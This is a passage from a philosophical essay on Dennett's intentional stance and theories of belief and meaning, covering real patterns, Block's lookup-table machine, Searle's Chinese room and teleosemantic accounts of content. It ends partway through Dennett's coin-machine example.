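The infant only has to consider where the ball is going, what is in its way and how it gets there, without attributing a belief to it. Psychologists have called this the "teleological stance" to distinguish it from the intentional stance. If infants attributed false beliefs, that would be better evidence that they use something like Dennett's procedure.

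Chuey and colleagues describe another study, in which 15-month-old infants watched a puppet show. Two rabbits looked on as a bear played the part of liking a toy that it kept in a box. Someone then moved the toy to another box. When the bear came back, one rabbit opened the new box for it and the other opened the old one. The infants could then reach for either rabbit.

When both rabbits had seen the toy move, 17 of 22 infants reached for the one that had opened the new box. When the rabbits had been away during the move, 19 of 24 reached for the one that had opened the old box, although the toy was no longer there. These infants seem to have preferred the rabbit that was *trying* to help, and to have taken into account what it had missed. Dennett says a false belief needs this kind of history. A more cautious explanation is that the infants kept track of where the rabbits had last seen the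 toy, without thinking of the rabbits as mistaken.

The experiments with barriers also count a little against the view that we predict others only by imagining ourselves in their place, because six-month-olds can't walk, let alone jump over barriers. A defender of that view can answer that infants do reach for things, usually by the shortest path, and may expect others to do the same. The experiments don't support Dennett's original ideal either, because an infant who expects a figure to jump no higher than it needs to hasn't assumed that the figure believes everything that follows from its beliefs.

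## Whether attributed beliefs are real

The intentional stance could give good predictions even if there were no beliefs. Sailors can find their position using the false assumption that the stars circle a fixed Earth. So even if we correctly predict that a mouse will go right by assuming it believes there is a cat on the left, we can still ask whether the mouse really believes anything.

In *True Believers*, Dennett claims that all there is to being a believer is being a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict from the intentional stance. To believe that there is a cat on the left is to be a system of this kind whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. Dennett maintains this claim, though he calls it "perverse".

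Dennett tries to combine two views of belief that most people think are incompatible. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus: it is an internal matter of fact that an outsider can only make good guesses about. On the second, it is like having style or talent, and the answer depends on the asker's interests. Dennett holds that belief is perfectly objective, but that only someone who uses the intentional stance can discern it.

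### The charge that beliefs are useful fictions

Stich took Dennett to be an instrumentalist, someone who values talk of beliefs as a tool for prediction without claiming that it describes anything inside the believer. Stich had good evidence for this reading, since Dennett had written that we could treat beliefs as "idealized fictions" in a calculus for predicting and explaining action. Dennett had also classed beliefs as what Hans Reichenbach called *abstracta*, which belong to our calculations, rather than *illata*, the hidden things that a theory posits.

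Dennett thought we say little about a mechanism when we attribute beliefs to it, and he illustrated this with two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's internal processes closely model those of a woman called Mary. Sally runs a quite different program, and her delays and slips may not match Mary's, but she performs the same actions. Mary's beliefs and desires are equally useful for predicting what all three will do, so Dennett would attribute them to all three.

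Stich also explains why this view appealed to Dennett. If people never really believe or want anything, it is hard to see how they can be responsible for what they do. If a belief had to be a particular state of the brain, or of a program running in it, scientists might discover that no such state is common to everyone who thinks that snow is white, and we would have to conclude that there is no such belief. If attributing a belief implies nothing about the mechanism, no such discovery can refute the attribution. But this does little to preserve responsibility if beliefs are fictions, because they can then hardly make anyone responsible.

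Dennett compared beliefs with centres of gravity. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) reports that philosophers attacked the comparison from opposite sides. Peter Smith thought centres of gravity were useful fictions, since the Earth and the Moon are not really two points. Fred Dretske thought they were real. Dennett replies that abstract objects are easy to come by. He defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. This point is as real as any centre of gravity, but it is useless, whereas centres of gravity help physicists represent real forces. The important question is whether beliefs also help us represent something real.

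### Nozick's Martians

Robert Nozick raised an objection in which Martians are so good at physics that they can predict everything we do from the movements of our particles. They can say days in advance what the Dow Jones index will be, without knowing that brokers or bids exist. They don't need to attribute beliefs to us, just as an engineer doesn't need to attribute them to a thermostat. It would then seem that we are believers only from the point of view of observers as limited as ourselves.

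Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and predict exactly how his fingers and vocal cords will move. He or someone else could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Dennett compares the order to a spark plug. Many different devices fit the socket and do the job, and anyone who understands the engine knows this.

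A Martian could reply that he can also calculate what the market would do given any other set of movements we describe. But he has to calculate each case separately, and he ends up with an enormous list of movements that have the same effect and no account of what they have in common. So he can predict every case but lacks a generalisation. Dennett's answer works if we accept, as we normally do in science, that a regularity is part of the world in addition to its instances.

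### Mrs Gardner's telephone call

Dennett then imagines a contest between a Martian and a human. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She asks someone she calls "dear" whether he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The human predicts that within an hour a large metal vehicle with rubber tyres will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one holding a bottle in a paper bag.

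The Martian makes the same prediction, but it takes him far more work. He has to calculate, for example, that the car will brake at an intersection five miles from the house, and that it would otherwise hit another car whose path he must also plot. The human knows nothing about the intersection, so her correct prediction looks like magic to him. He can't see how she knew that the man who got out to buy the bottle would get back in.

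Her prediction is good because it doesn't depend on such details. If the road had been closed, the driver would have taken another, and if the shop had sold out of one wine, he would have bought a different one. Dennett says patterns of belief and desire can absorb a great many physical disturbances of this sort.

Dennett admits that the story has a flaw. The Martian is betting against his opponent, so he already treats her as someone with beliefs and a desire to win, and it is odd that he misses the same pattern in the Gardners. Dennett suggests that she might disguise herself as a Martian. He also concludes from the flaw that anyone who observes, predicts and communicates has to take the intentional stance towards himself, so even the Martians must have the concept of belief.

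A member of the audience at Oxford also objected that if the Martian includes his opponent's body in his calculations, he will know every word of her prediction in advance, and it won't surprise him. Dennett replied that the Martian would still be baffled that a mechanism with so little information about the car produced a true sentence about it. This reply is only partly convincing, because the Martian can trace both her words and the car's arrival back to the telephone call. But he would have to recalculate everything to find out whether her prediction would still have come true in a traffic jam, while she already has good reason to think it would.

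We can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but our choice doesn't affect how well it would work. This answers the charge that belief depends entirely on the observer. It doesn't yet explain what a pattern is, or how a real pattern differs from an imagined one.

### When a pattern is real

*Real Patterns* uses six small pictures, frames A to F, to explain what makes a pattern real. A program printed each frame as ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones. Without noise, this would produce five black squares, a pattern Dennett calls "bar code". The program also added varying amounts of random noise. Frame D is almost perfect. Frames A and C each have 25 per cent noise, in different places. In frame F the noise has destroyed the pattern, and readers have to take Dennett's word that the same program printed it.

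To decide whether the bar code is really there in a given frame, Dennett asks how much information we would need to send someone an exact copy. We can always send the "bit map", which lists the colour of every dot and takes 900 bits. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than a complete list like this. Dennett adopts the definition and concludes that data contain a real pattern if *some* description of them is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can find it. For example, we can describe frame D as "bar code, except for dots 57, 88" and so on.

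We can't shorten the message by sending only the letter "F", because a system of names has to work for any frame we might want to send. There are $2^{900}$ possible frames, so each name would need as many bits as the bit map.

Dennett doesn't work out the lengths of his descriptions, but we can estimate them. Suppose that it takes 40 bits to say "bar code", and that noise reverses each dot with probability $p$. We then have to say which dots are wrong. Giving the number of one dot takes about ten bits, since $\log_2 900 \approx 9.8$. This is fine for frame D, which has few wrong dots. But if a quarter of the dots in frame A are wrong, a simple list of 225 numbers would take about 2,200 bits, much more than the bit map. We need a better code for the exceptions, and information theory tells us how short the best one can be on average:

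$$900\,\bigl[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\bigr]\ \text{bits}$$

| Share of dots reversed | Bits for the exceptions | Total, with 40 bits for "bar code" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 73 | 113 |
| 1 in 10 | 422 | 462 |
| 1 in 4 | 730 | 770 |
| 1 in 3 | 826 | 866 |
| 1 in 2 | 900 | 940 |

When a quarter of the dots are wrong, as in frames A and C, the description is still shorter than the 900-bit bit map, though only by about a seventh, so the bar code in those frames is real. When half are wrong, mentioning the bar code makes the description longer, as Dennett says of frame F.

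Often we don't want an exact copy. If we care how much noise there is but not where it is, frames A and C have the same pattern. A copy editor goes further and removes the noise.

What people notice depends on their senses and their training. If we wrote out the 900 bits of a noisy frame as a string of letters and digits, hardly anyone would see a pattern in it. Expert chess players can remember the position of the pieces in a real game after a glance, but they do much worse when the pieces are arranged at random. Dennett holds that the patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them, and that observers differ only in which ones they can detect.

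This makes real patterns very common. James McAllister, a philosopher of science, points out that empirical data exhibit many patterns, and asks how we can tell which are evidence of a phenomenon in the world. According to Geometry Matters, Millhouse proposes a stricter test, on which a pattern is less likely to be real if we need a complicated interpretation to find it. Something like this seems necessary, because with a complicated enough code book, someone could read the random dots of frame F as a game of chess. We ought therefore to count the length of the code book as part of the description.

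### A chess player made of cells

The frames are static, so Dennett turns to the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Horton Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. Each cell has eight neighbours, and a single rule determines its state at every tick of the clock. If exactly two of its neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on. Otherwise it will be off.

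Suppose three cells in a horizontal row are on and all the others are off. The middle cell has two neighbours that are on, so it stays on. Each end cell has only one, so it goes off. The cells directly above and below the middle one each have three, so they come on. The line is now vertical, and at the next tick it becomes horizontal again.

Another arrangement, the five-cell "glider", changes shape and after four ticks reappears one cell further along a diagonal. A larger arrangement called an "eater" can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. Anyone who knows these facts can predict what will happen without applying the rule to every cell. The prediction may be wrong, though, because stray debris can break a glider or an eater.

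In principle, one can build a computer out of gliders and eaters that will run any program. William Poundstone estimated that a version that could also copy itself would need about ten trillion cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across. If such a computer were playing chess, someone who knew this could predict its next move by working out a good one in her head, instead of calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks.

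The example improves on the Martians because we know the whole physics of this world and can all apply its rule. Yet someone who only applied the rule would miss the gliders and the chess. The code book that matches arrangements of cells to chess moves may be long, but we have to compile it only once, and it saves us an enormous calculation at every move.

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the galaxy believes anything about its queen. Dennett has shown that there is a real pattern we can describe by talking about beliefs. The claim that believing *consists* in having such a pattern goes further, and compression can't establish it. This claim is most plausible if nothing else could make the difference between a believer and something that only behaves like one, and Dennett's critics dispute that condition.

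### Two good descriptions of one person

Dennett also uses noisy patterns to argue that there may be no fact about which of two accounts of a person's beliefs is correct. He first supposes that Jones and Brown are betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and expects errors only five per cent of the time. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones answers that his own pattern takes less work to use, so he can make more bets, and that he couldn't be getting rich from it if it were an illusion.

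We can compare such descriptions with a measure that Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, recommends because, unlike Chaitin's, it is one that we can compute in practice. It adds the length of the pattern $M$ to the length of the corrections we need to recover the data $D$ from it:

$$\text{total length}=L(M)+L(D\mid M)$$

Consider the string 0101001001010010. For simplicity, we can follow Gładziejewski in counting one bit for each wrong digit and none for the word "repeat". If Jones describes the string as "01, eight times", his pattern takes two bits and gets six digits wrong, for a total of eight. If Brown describes it as "01010010, twice", his pattern takes eight bits and gets no digits wrong, so his total is also eight. The two descriptions are equally good, but if the string continues, Jones expects the sixth new digit to be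 1, while Brown expects it to be 0.

This tie won't last if the string continues as before. After 32 digits, Jones's total is 14 and Brown's is still eight. A description's pattern adds a fixed amount to its total however long the string is, while its mistakes accumulate. So two descriptions can remain equally good by this measure only if they make mistakes about equally often.

Dennett describes a case in which two men, Brown and Jones, interpret the behaviour of a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but they treat different parts of her behaviour as noise. When their predictions differ, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is. Neither man can find a pattern in his failures that would help him improve his account. Dennett concludes that the patterns the two men see in Ella's behaviour are equally real, and that there is no deeper fact about which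 of them describes her beliefs.

Donald Davidson also accepted that more than one interpretation can fit a person, but he compared choosing between them to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett thinks interpretations can disagree more seriously. For example, one interpreter, Brown, might predict that Ella will kill herself, and another, Jones, that she won't.

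If Ella does kill herself, Brown seems to have been right about her. One might add that the evidence must have favoured him at least in the last few seconds, as she carried out her decision. Dennett replies that Jones can count his failed prediction as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Someone who knew more about her brain might have predicted her death, but neither man was making predictions at that level.

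Dennett is right that one failure, however terrible, doesn't refute a method of prediction. But the example is harder to believe than he suggests. An intention to kill oneself is usually connected with many other things a person thinks and does, so an account of Ella that missed it should go wrong elsewhere too. In *True Believers*, Dennett himself endorsed the computer scientist John McCarthy's comparison of interpreting a person to breaking a code. The more enciphered text we have, the less likely it is that two unrelated solutions will both fit it. He said there that radically different interpretations of a human being were a practically negligible possibility.

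The idea that there may be no fact about what someone believes is more plausible when that person is confused. A man in a bar once telephoned a biologist to settle a bet about whether rabbits were birds. When the biologist said no, the man said "Damn!" It isn't clear whether he had believed that rabbits were birds, and perhaps nothing would settle it. Dennett says the same of people who deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs. He compares them to a partly melted amplifier, for which nobody can draw a wiring diagram.

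### A machine that looks up its replies

Many philosophers think that behaviour, however predictable, can't make something a believer if the wrong sort of process produces it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes a machine that could hold an hour's typed conversation as sensibly as any person. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party's contributions are all sensible. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything the two parties have typed so far, and types its next line.

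Block thinks this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He argues that programmers could in principle make a similar table for everything a robot does, not just its typing, because an intelligent being's senses could supply only a finite number of different inputs in a finite time.

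Dennett seems committed to saying that the machine is a believer, since the intentional stance would predict its replies as well as it predicts Aunt Bertha's. Block concludes instead that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He rules out only some kinds of mechanism, and would count Martians as intelligent even if their psychological mechanisms were quite different from ours.

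Christopher Peacocke imagines a human body that a distant computer controls by radio. The body walks and talks as a believer would, but it seems wrong to say that it has beliefs, because nothing inside it works out what to do. Block notes that a two-way radio also gives sensible replies, but only because somebody is at the other end. Dennett has a fairly good answer to Peacocke's example, which is that we have drawn the boundary of the system in the wrong place. If we include the computer, the cause of the behaviour is inside the system. But if the computer only looks up each movement in a table, changing the boundary doesn't help, because the whole system then works like Block's machine.

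Dennett's reply to machines of this kind rests on the size of the table. Block gives the figures himself. There are about $10^{30}$ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If $10^{15}$ of these make sense, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, the number of conversations is:

$$(10^{15})^{100}=10^{1500}$$

This is far greater than the number of particles in the universe. Dennett stresses that designing a flexible system leads to this combinatorial explosion, and that the finite, compact brain has somehow solved the problem. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) argues similarly that no machine could pass such a test by memorising its answers. So if something keeps up a sensible conversation, we can be sure it isn't looking up its replies in a complete table.

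Block answers that he needs only a possible machine, not one that anybody could build. He also suggests that a smaller table and a few conversational tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and stop listening. The first answer is the important one. Because the table would have to be impossibly large, behaviour is very good evidence of the right sort of inner process. But Dennett makes the stronger claim that being a believer is nothing more than behaving predictably in the right way. A machine too large to build can still be a counterexample to that claim, because it is about what believing is.

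Dennett could accept the counterexample and say that the giant machine would have beliefs. Or he could require a believer to produce its behaviour from something vastly shorter than a list of all its replies. A brain does this, whereas Block's table lists every reply separately, like the bit map of a frame. This seems to be the right distinction, but it is a condition on what happens inside the system. When others proposed that intelligence must avoid an explosive search, Block pointed out that they had conceded his main point, and he could say the same here.

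### From a thermostat to a believer

Dennett thinks his view puts severe demands on what is inside a believer. To show this, he starts with a thermostat and lets us attribute to it half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But the thermostat has no concept of a room or a boiler. The same device would control the water level if we connected it to a tank, or the speed if we connected it to a train. We can say only that it believes some $A$ to be too $F$. We say its state is about this boiler only because the device is attached to it.

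Suppose we improve a thermostat. We give it an eye that can recognise shivering people and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. We also give it enough geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It chooses the fuel for the boiler, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition gives its inner states more connections to one another and to the house, and leaves fewer other jobs that the device could do. If we moved it to a train, it would detect the change. Eventually only one interpretation of its states works in practice, though others remain possible in principle. Dennett says we can then credit it with beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in.

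Dennett thinks a thermostat and a person differ only in degree, but the difference is enormous. Twin Earth, a philosopher's imaginary planet that looks exactly like ours, could still fool us, whereas it takes very little to fool a thermostat. This is a good answer to the complaint that Dennett can't tell us what a belief is about, or that he treats a thermostat and a person alike.

The example is less useful against Block. Any device we could build would need a complicated inner organisation to recognise shivering people and compare fuel prices. But Block's robot could do these things by looking up each movement in a table. The only obstacle to building it is the size of the table, and if the robot is possible at all, it passes Dennett's test without that organisation.

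### Sentences in the head

Jerry Fodor held that having beliefs requires more than a complicated inner organisation. In his view, beliefs are states in the head that are structured like sentences and cause what we do. On this "language of thought" hypothesis, someone who believes that there is milk in the fridge has a brain state with parts that correspond roughly to "milk" and "fridge". When she infers something from her belief, a physical process in her brain follows the steps of the inference.

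Dennett argues that a belief can be a cause without being a distinct state inside the believer. A natural objection is that if beliefs are only patterns in behaviour, they can't cause anything, since a pattern can't move a person's legs. Dennett replies that we find causes by changing one thing and seeing what else changes. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing the colour of the letters makes less difference than changing what passers-by take the sign to mean. We can therefore predict the crowd best by asking what people will believe, and Dennett thinks this is enough to make belief a cause. An explanation of why a muscle contracts must still mention nerves, but nothing in the example implies that there is one event in the nerves for each belief.

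As Dennett describes him, Fodor also thinks that the pattern in our behaviour must come from a cleaner pattern inside us, which noise has partly hidden. The program produced frames A to F in this way, by printing perfect squares and then adding noise. Dennett made another set of pictures by a nearly opposite method. He began with black dots scattered most thickly around five positions in each row. A program then repeatedly picked three dots, one above another, and gave all three the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp black bars gradually appeared, though the program never contained a perfect copy of them. Dennett suggests that our beliefs may likewise look sharp because we have to report them in separate words, although what goes on in the brain is much less tidy.

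In *True Believers*, Dennett had been friendlier to the language of thought. He expected some loose version of it to prove correct, because a brain with finite resources can learn new words and theories almost without limit, and human language is the only system we know of that is flexible enough for this. But he thought its defenders were confusing two empirical claims. One is that there is a real pattern in what people do, which we describe in terms of beliefs. The other is that a second pattern in the brain, with roughly the same structure, produces the first. He considered the first claim established beyond doubt, but thought the reasons for the second were good rather than overwhelming, especially since every detailed model of a language of thought had itself run into a combinatorial explosion.

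This seems to be Dennett's most successful reply. If we can predict when someone will go to the fridge, we have evidence of a stable pattern in her behaviour, but very little evidence of how her brain stores information. Even if neuroscientists found nothing in her brain that resembles a sentence, it would be odd to conclude that she had never believed there was milk in the fridge.

### Realist, instrumentalist or behaviourist

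Dennett calls his view "mild realism" and places it in the middle of a range of five positions. Fodor is the strongest realist about beliefs, and Davidson is a more moderate one. Richard Rorty held that the pattern exists only for the observer. Dennett answers that astrologers also see patterns, but they make money only by selling them, never by betting on them. Paul Churchland denied that there are beliefs at all, because he expected neuroscientists to find a much better pattern. Dennett agrees that neuroscientists may be able to predict more of what we do, but he doubts that many people will want to use a description nearly as long as the bit map, which records every detail.

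Commentators disagree about how to classify Dennett's view. Stich called him an instrumentalist in 1981, before *Real Patterns*. Gładziejewski describes the view in that paper as a moderate form of realism. In *Get Real* (1994), Dennett replies to "Dennett's Logical Behaviorism", an essay by Brian McLaughlin and John O'Leary-Hawthorne. Logical behaviourism is usually the doctrine that we can translate statements about the mind into statements about behaviour. Dennett never offered such translations, and he agreed with Chisholm that we can't define beliefs one at a time. But the label fits his claim that two systems with the same behaviour must have the same beliefs, and Block's machine is a problem for that claim.

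"Moderate realism" describes Dennett's 1991 view better than "instrumentalism" does, because he says that the patterns exist whether or not anyone finds them useful. But it is an unusual realism, because it allows two incompatible accounts of Ella to be equally correct. Dennett declined to choose between the two labels and said that his view was clearer than either.

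## Whether machines borrow their meaning from people

Dennett explains why a chess computer won't take a knight by saying it knows that it would later lose a rook if it did. This is literally true on his account of what a believer is. Many philosophers agree that such descriptions can predict the computer's moves but deny that it has the belief. They think its states are about rooks only because people use them to stand for rooks, as people do with a diagram in a chess book.

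Books were already a problem for Brentano's claim that only mental things have intentionality, because their sentences are about things. The usual answer, which Chisholm gave and which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to John Haugeland, Searle and Fodor, is that sentences get their meaning from the thoughts people use them to express, so their intentionality is derived. The thoughts have original intentionality, which doesn't come from anybody's use of them.

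Dennett rejects this answer in "Evolution, Error and Intentionality" (1987), but he also shows how easily it extends to machines. An encyclopedia has derived intentionality. Putting its text into a computer that answers typed questions only makes it easier to consult, though a naive user may think that somebody is replying. A chess computer has the goal of beating us, but we gave it that goal for our own purposes. Dennett calls this line of thought persuasive but "not really an argument", though Searle had offered an argument for it in 1980.

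### Intrinsic, derived and as-if intentionality

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle compares three remarks:

- "I am thirsty," from someone who has drunk nothing all day.
- "My lawn is thirsty," from someone who hasn't watered it for a week.
- "In French, 'j'ai grand soif' means 'I am very thirsty.'"

The thirsty person really wants to drink, and Searle calls the intentionality of her desire intrinsic. The French words have derived intentionality. They really mean something, but only because French speakers use them that way. The lawn has neither kind. It is only *as if* the lawn wanted water, and calling it thirsty is a metaphor for how dry it is. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality* explains that Searle thinks the meaning of language rests on the more basic, biological intentionality of the mind.

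Chisholm's cash register involves both derived and as-if intentionality. The "12" on its slip has derived intentionality because we use that mark for a number. If we also say that the register *knows* its sums, we speak as if it had a mind. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, says such talk comes naturally because our tools are extensions of our purposes. We say, for example, that an automatic door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell, but he doesn't think this shows that doors know anything.

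### The Chinese room

Searle argued against strong AI, his name for the thesis that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He had no objection to weak AI, which treats computers as useful tools for studying the mind. On this view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, even a computer's calculation is only as-if calculation.

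Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate the hamburger, but a computer running the program could print the right answer because the programmers had given it general information about restaurants.

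Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and the characters are meaningless squiggles to him. People outside pass him two more batches, with rules in English for matching characters by their shapes and for passing certain characters back. Unknown to him, the batches are background information, a story and some questions, and what he passes back are the answers. In time, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. We can set out the argument in four steps:

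1. A program consists of rules for handling symbols, which it distinguishes only by their form.
2. Someone who knows no Chinese could follow any such program for answering questions in Chinese.
3. He would still not understand Chinese.
4. So running a program is not enough, by itself, for understanding Chinese.

The first step defines what Searle means by a program. A critic might object that a running computer also has physical parts that cause things to happen, but Searle replies that these don't belong to the program, because the same program could run on quite different parts. Even a program that copied every nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's brain could run on water pipes, with a man turning the valves. Searle thinks it absurd that the man and the pipes together would understand Chinese.

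The second step is an idealisation, because a man with a rule book would be hopelessly slow, but Searle only needs the step to be possible. His argument therefore applies to every program, however cleverly organised, which makes it broader than Block's argument about a machine that looks up whole conversations in a table.

The third step is very hard to deny. Most of the controversy is about the fourth, because it draws a conclusion about what running the program can achieve from what the man understands.

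Searle combines this conclusion with the claim that human and animal intentionality is a product of causal features of the brain. It follows that the brain doesn't produce intentionality just by running a program, and that anything else that produces it must have causal powers equal to the brain's. Searle holds that machines can think, since our brains are such machines, though people often take him to deny it. He adds that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think, and that Martians might think with a different chemistry, just as photosynthesis might be possible without chlorophyll. But he doesn't say which causal powers matter, and this weakens his position. We know roughly what chlorophyll does for a plant, so we could look for another chemical that does the same, but we don't know what to look for in a Martian.

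The Quillette essay *Do Androids Dream?* (2025), published after Searle's death that September, still uses his Chinese room argument to distinguish what AI systems do from human thought.

### The systems reply and the robot reply

According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that does. The system also includes the rule book, the stored characters and his scratch paper.

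Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the characters, do everything in his head and work outdoors. The system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Searle concludes that the system wouldn't either, since it is just a part of him. This inference is weak, because a part can do things that the whole does not, as when a cell in a man's liver divides but the man doesn't.

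Searle has a better answer to the claim that the man now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. The English subsystem connects the word "hamburger" with hamburgers. The Chinese one only follows "squiggle squiggle" with "squoggle squoggle". The only reason to credit it with understanding is that a program produces the right answers, and the dispute is about whether that is enough. Searle adds that we can also describe the stomach as processing information according to a program, yet nobody thinks that stomachs understand anything.

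This shows that the systems reply doesn't prove the system understands. But Searle hasn't proved that it doesn't, because the man's sincere report that the characters mean nothing to him is evidence only about the man. Searle's argument will convince people who already doubt that such systems can understand, but probably not defenders of strong AI.

Defenders of the robot reply grant that Schank's computer understood nothing, because it had no contact with hamburgers. They propose putting the computer in a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it can find hamburgers and eat them. Searle first points out that they are conceding that understanding takes more than handling symbols, because they add causal relations with the world. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the characters that reach him come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the robot's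 legs, but he doesn't know this. He matches shapes as before, and he concludes that neither he nor the robot has the relevant intentional states.

This answer is less convincing than the original example. If a certain character reaches him only when a hamburger is in front of the camera, the character is connected with hamburgers whether or not he knows it, and a nerve cell in a diner's brain doesn't know about hamburgers either. Searle may still be right that such a connection isn't enough for meaning, but his ignorance inside the robot doesn't show it. To decide, we need to know what sort of connection with the world could make an inner state be about something.

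### What a frog's signal means

Several philosophers have tried to describe such a connection without mentioning anyone's thoughts. If they succeeded, they would have explained original intentionality in terms of ordinary natural facts. A good test case is the frog, whose vision Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues studied in "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" (1959). A signal from the eye makes the frog snap at small, dark, moving things. These are usually flies, but the frog will also snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. If the signal means that there is a fly, it is false when a pellet causes it. If it means only that something small and dark is moving, it is true, and the frog has made no mistake at this stage.

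Fred Dretske began with the idea that a state means what it reliably indicates. Smoke indicates fire because, roughly, there is no smoke without fire. More exactly, a state of a device carries information about a property if, by a law of nature, the device would not be in that state unless something had the property. A compass indicates where the North Pole is but not where polar bears live, even if they live at the pole, because no law keeps them there. So reports of what a compass indicates break the substitution rule, as belief reports do, but less often. If a law connects electric current with voltage, a meter that indicates one also indicates the other, but a person can know about the current without knowing about the voltage.

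On this account the frog's signal can't mean *fly*, because pellets cause it too. It means at most *small dark thing moving*, so the frog has made no mistake. Anything else that sets off the signal becomes part of what it indicates, as the fox became part of what Karl meant by "Hund" on Carnap's definition. Fodor calls this the disjunction problem, because the meaning becomes a list joined by "or".

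Dretske's solution was that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, and that it can acquire this function through learning. Suppose a young frog learns to rely on a signal while only flies cause it. The signal then has the function of indicating flies, so if a pellet later sets it off, it misrepresents the pellet as a fly. Dennett reports that Fodor asked whether a whistle blows to mark the end of the learning period. Any line between learning and using the signal seems arbitrary. The solution also gives no content to a signal the frog has from birth. Dretske accepted this and told Dennett that he didn't think there could be innate beliefs.

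Ruth Millikan explains function by natural selection. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is what helped animals with hearts survive. A heart that fails to pump still has that function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan doesn't think every function involves aboutness, since hearts aren't about anything. She claims that something can misrepresent only if it has a function it can fail to fulfil. A representation also needs one mechanism that produces it and another that uses it, and the two must have evolved to cooperate.

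The frog's eye produces the signal, and the system that controls snapping uses it. Snapping helped past frogs survive when it caught something they could eat. So on Millikan's principles the signal seems to mean something like *food there*, and the pellet makes it false even if the frog's eye and tongue work perfectly. This is a clear advantage over Dretske's first account. But selection doesn't obviously favour *food* over *fly*, or over *small dark thing* in a pond where nearly all such things were flies.

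Tyler Burge objected in 2010 that it is a deep mistake to equate truth with the fulfilment of a biological function. A function concerns practical success, and a state can be useful without being true, as in Stich's example of the animal that avoids harmless food. Many animals have detectors for patterns that are symmetrical about a vertical axis. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is because, before there were buildings, the main thing with such a pattern was another animal facing them. A fish that flees whenever its detector responds can do well even if most of the alarms are false. Millikan can answer that the detector evolved because of the occasions when a predator was there, and that these occasions fix what its response means. This gives a rule for deciding which alarms are false, but Burge could say that the rule only identifies when fleeing was useful and doesn't explain why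 the fish's state can be true or false at all.

Fodor wanted to explain error without functions. His example is a man who sees a cow, takes it for a horse and says "horse". Both horses and cows can cause him to say "horse", but the two connections are not equal:

- If horses didn't cause him to say "horse", cows wouldn't either.
- If cows didn't cause him to say "horse", horses still would.

The mistaken uses depend on the correct ones, and the correct ones don't depend on the mistakes. So "horse" means *horse*.

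Fodor's rule seems to give a different result for the frog. Flies and pellets set off its signal in the same way, by being small, dark and in motion. If we altered the frog's eye so that flies no longer set off the signal, pellets would presumably stop setting it off too, and vice versa. The two connections depend on each other equally, so under the rule the signal means *small dark thing moving* and the frog isn't wrong about the pellet. A follower of Fodor can accept this and say that only creatures with more complicated minds make mistakes of this sort.

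Dennett objects that the same difficulty arises for the man and the cow. To say that the cow caused an error, Fodor must already know that "horse" means *horse*, and not *horse or anything that looks like one from here*. If it meant the latter, the man would have been right. Dennett thinks Fodor can only rule out the second meaning by looking inward to see what he means, or by appealing to what his states are *for*, which Fodor wanted to avoid.

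### The coin machine in Panama

Dretske and Fodor both assume that there is a fact about what a mental state means and that a good theory should identify it. Dennett argues against this assumption in his essay, beginning with the example of a drinks machine.

The machine has a coin tester that its makers designed to accept American quarters. When it accepts one, it goes into a state that Dennett calls Q. Some worthless metal discs also put it into Q, but these cases are mistakes only because the makers and owners want quarters. Nothing inside the device determines whether it is a quarter detector that sometimes goes wrong or a perfect detector of quarters-or-discs.

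Now somebody ships the device to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints made Panama's quarter-balboa coins from the same stock as American quarters, and ordinary machines can't distinguish the two. The device hasn't changed, but the owner of the Panamanian machine wants quarter-balboas, so it now counts as a mistake when an American quarter puts the device into the old state.

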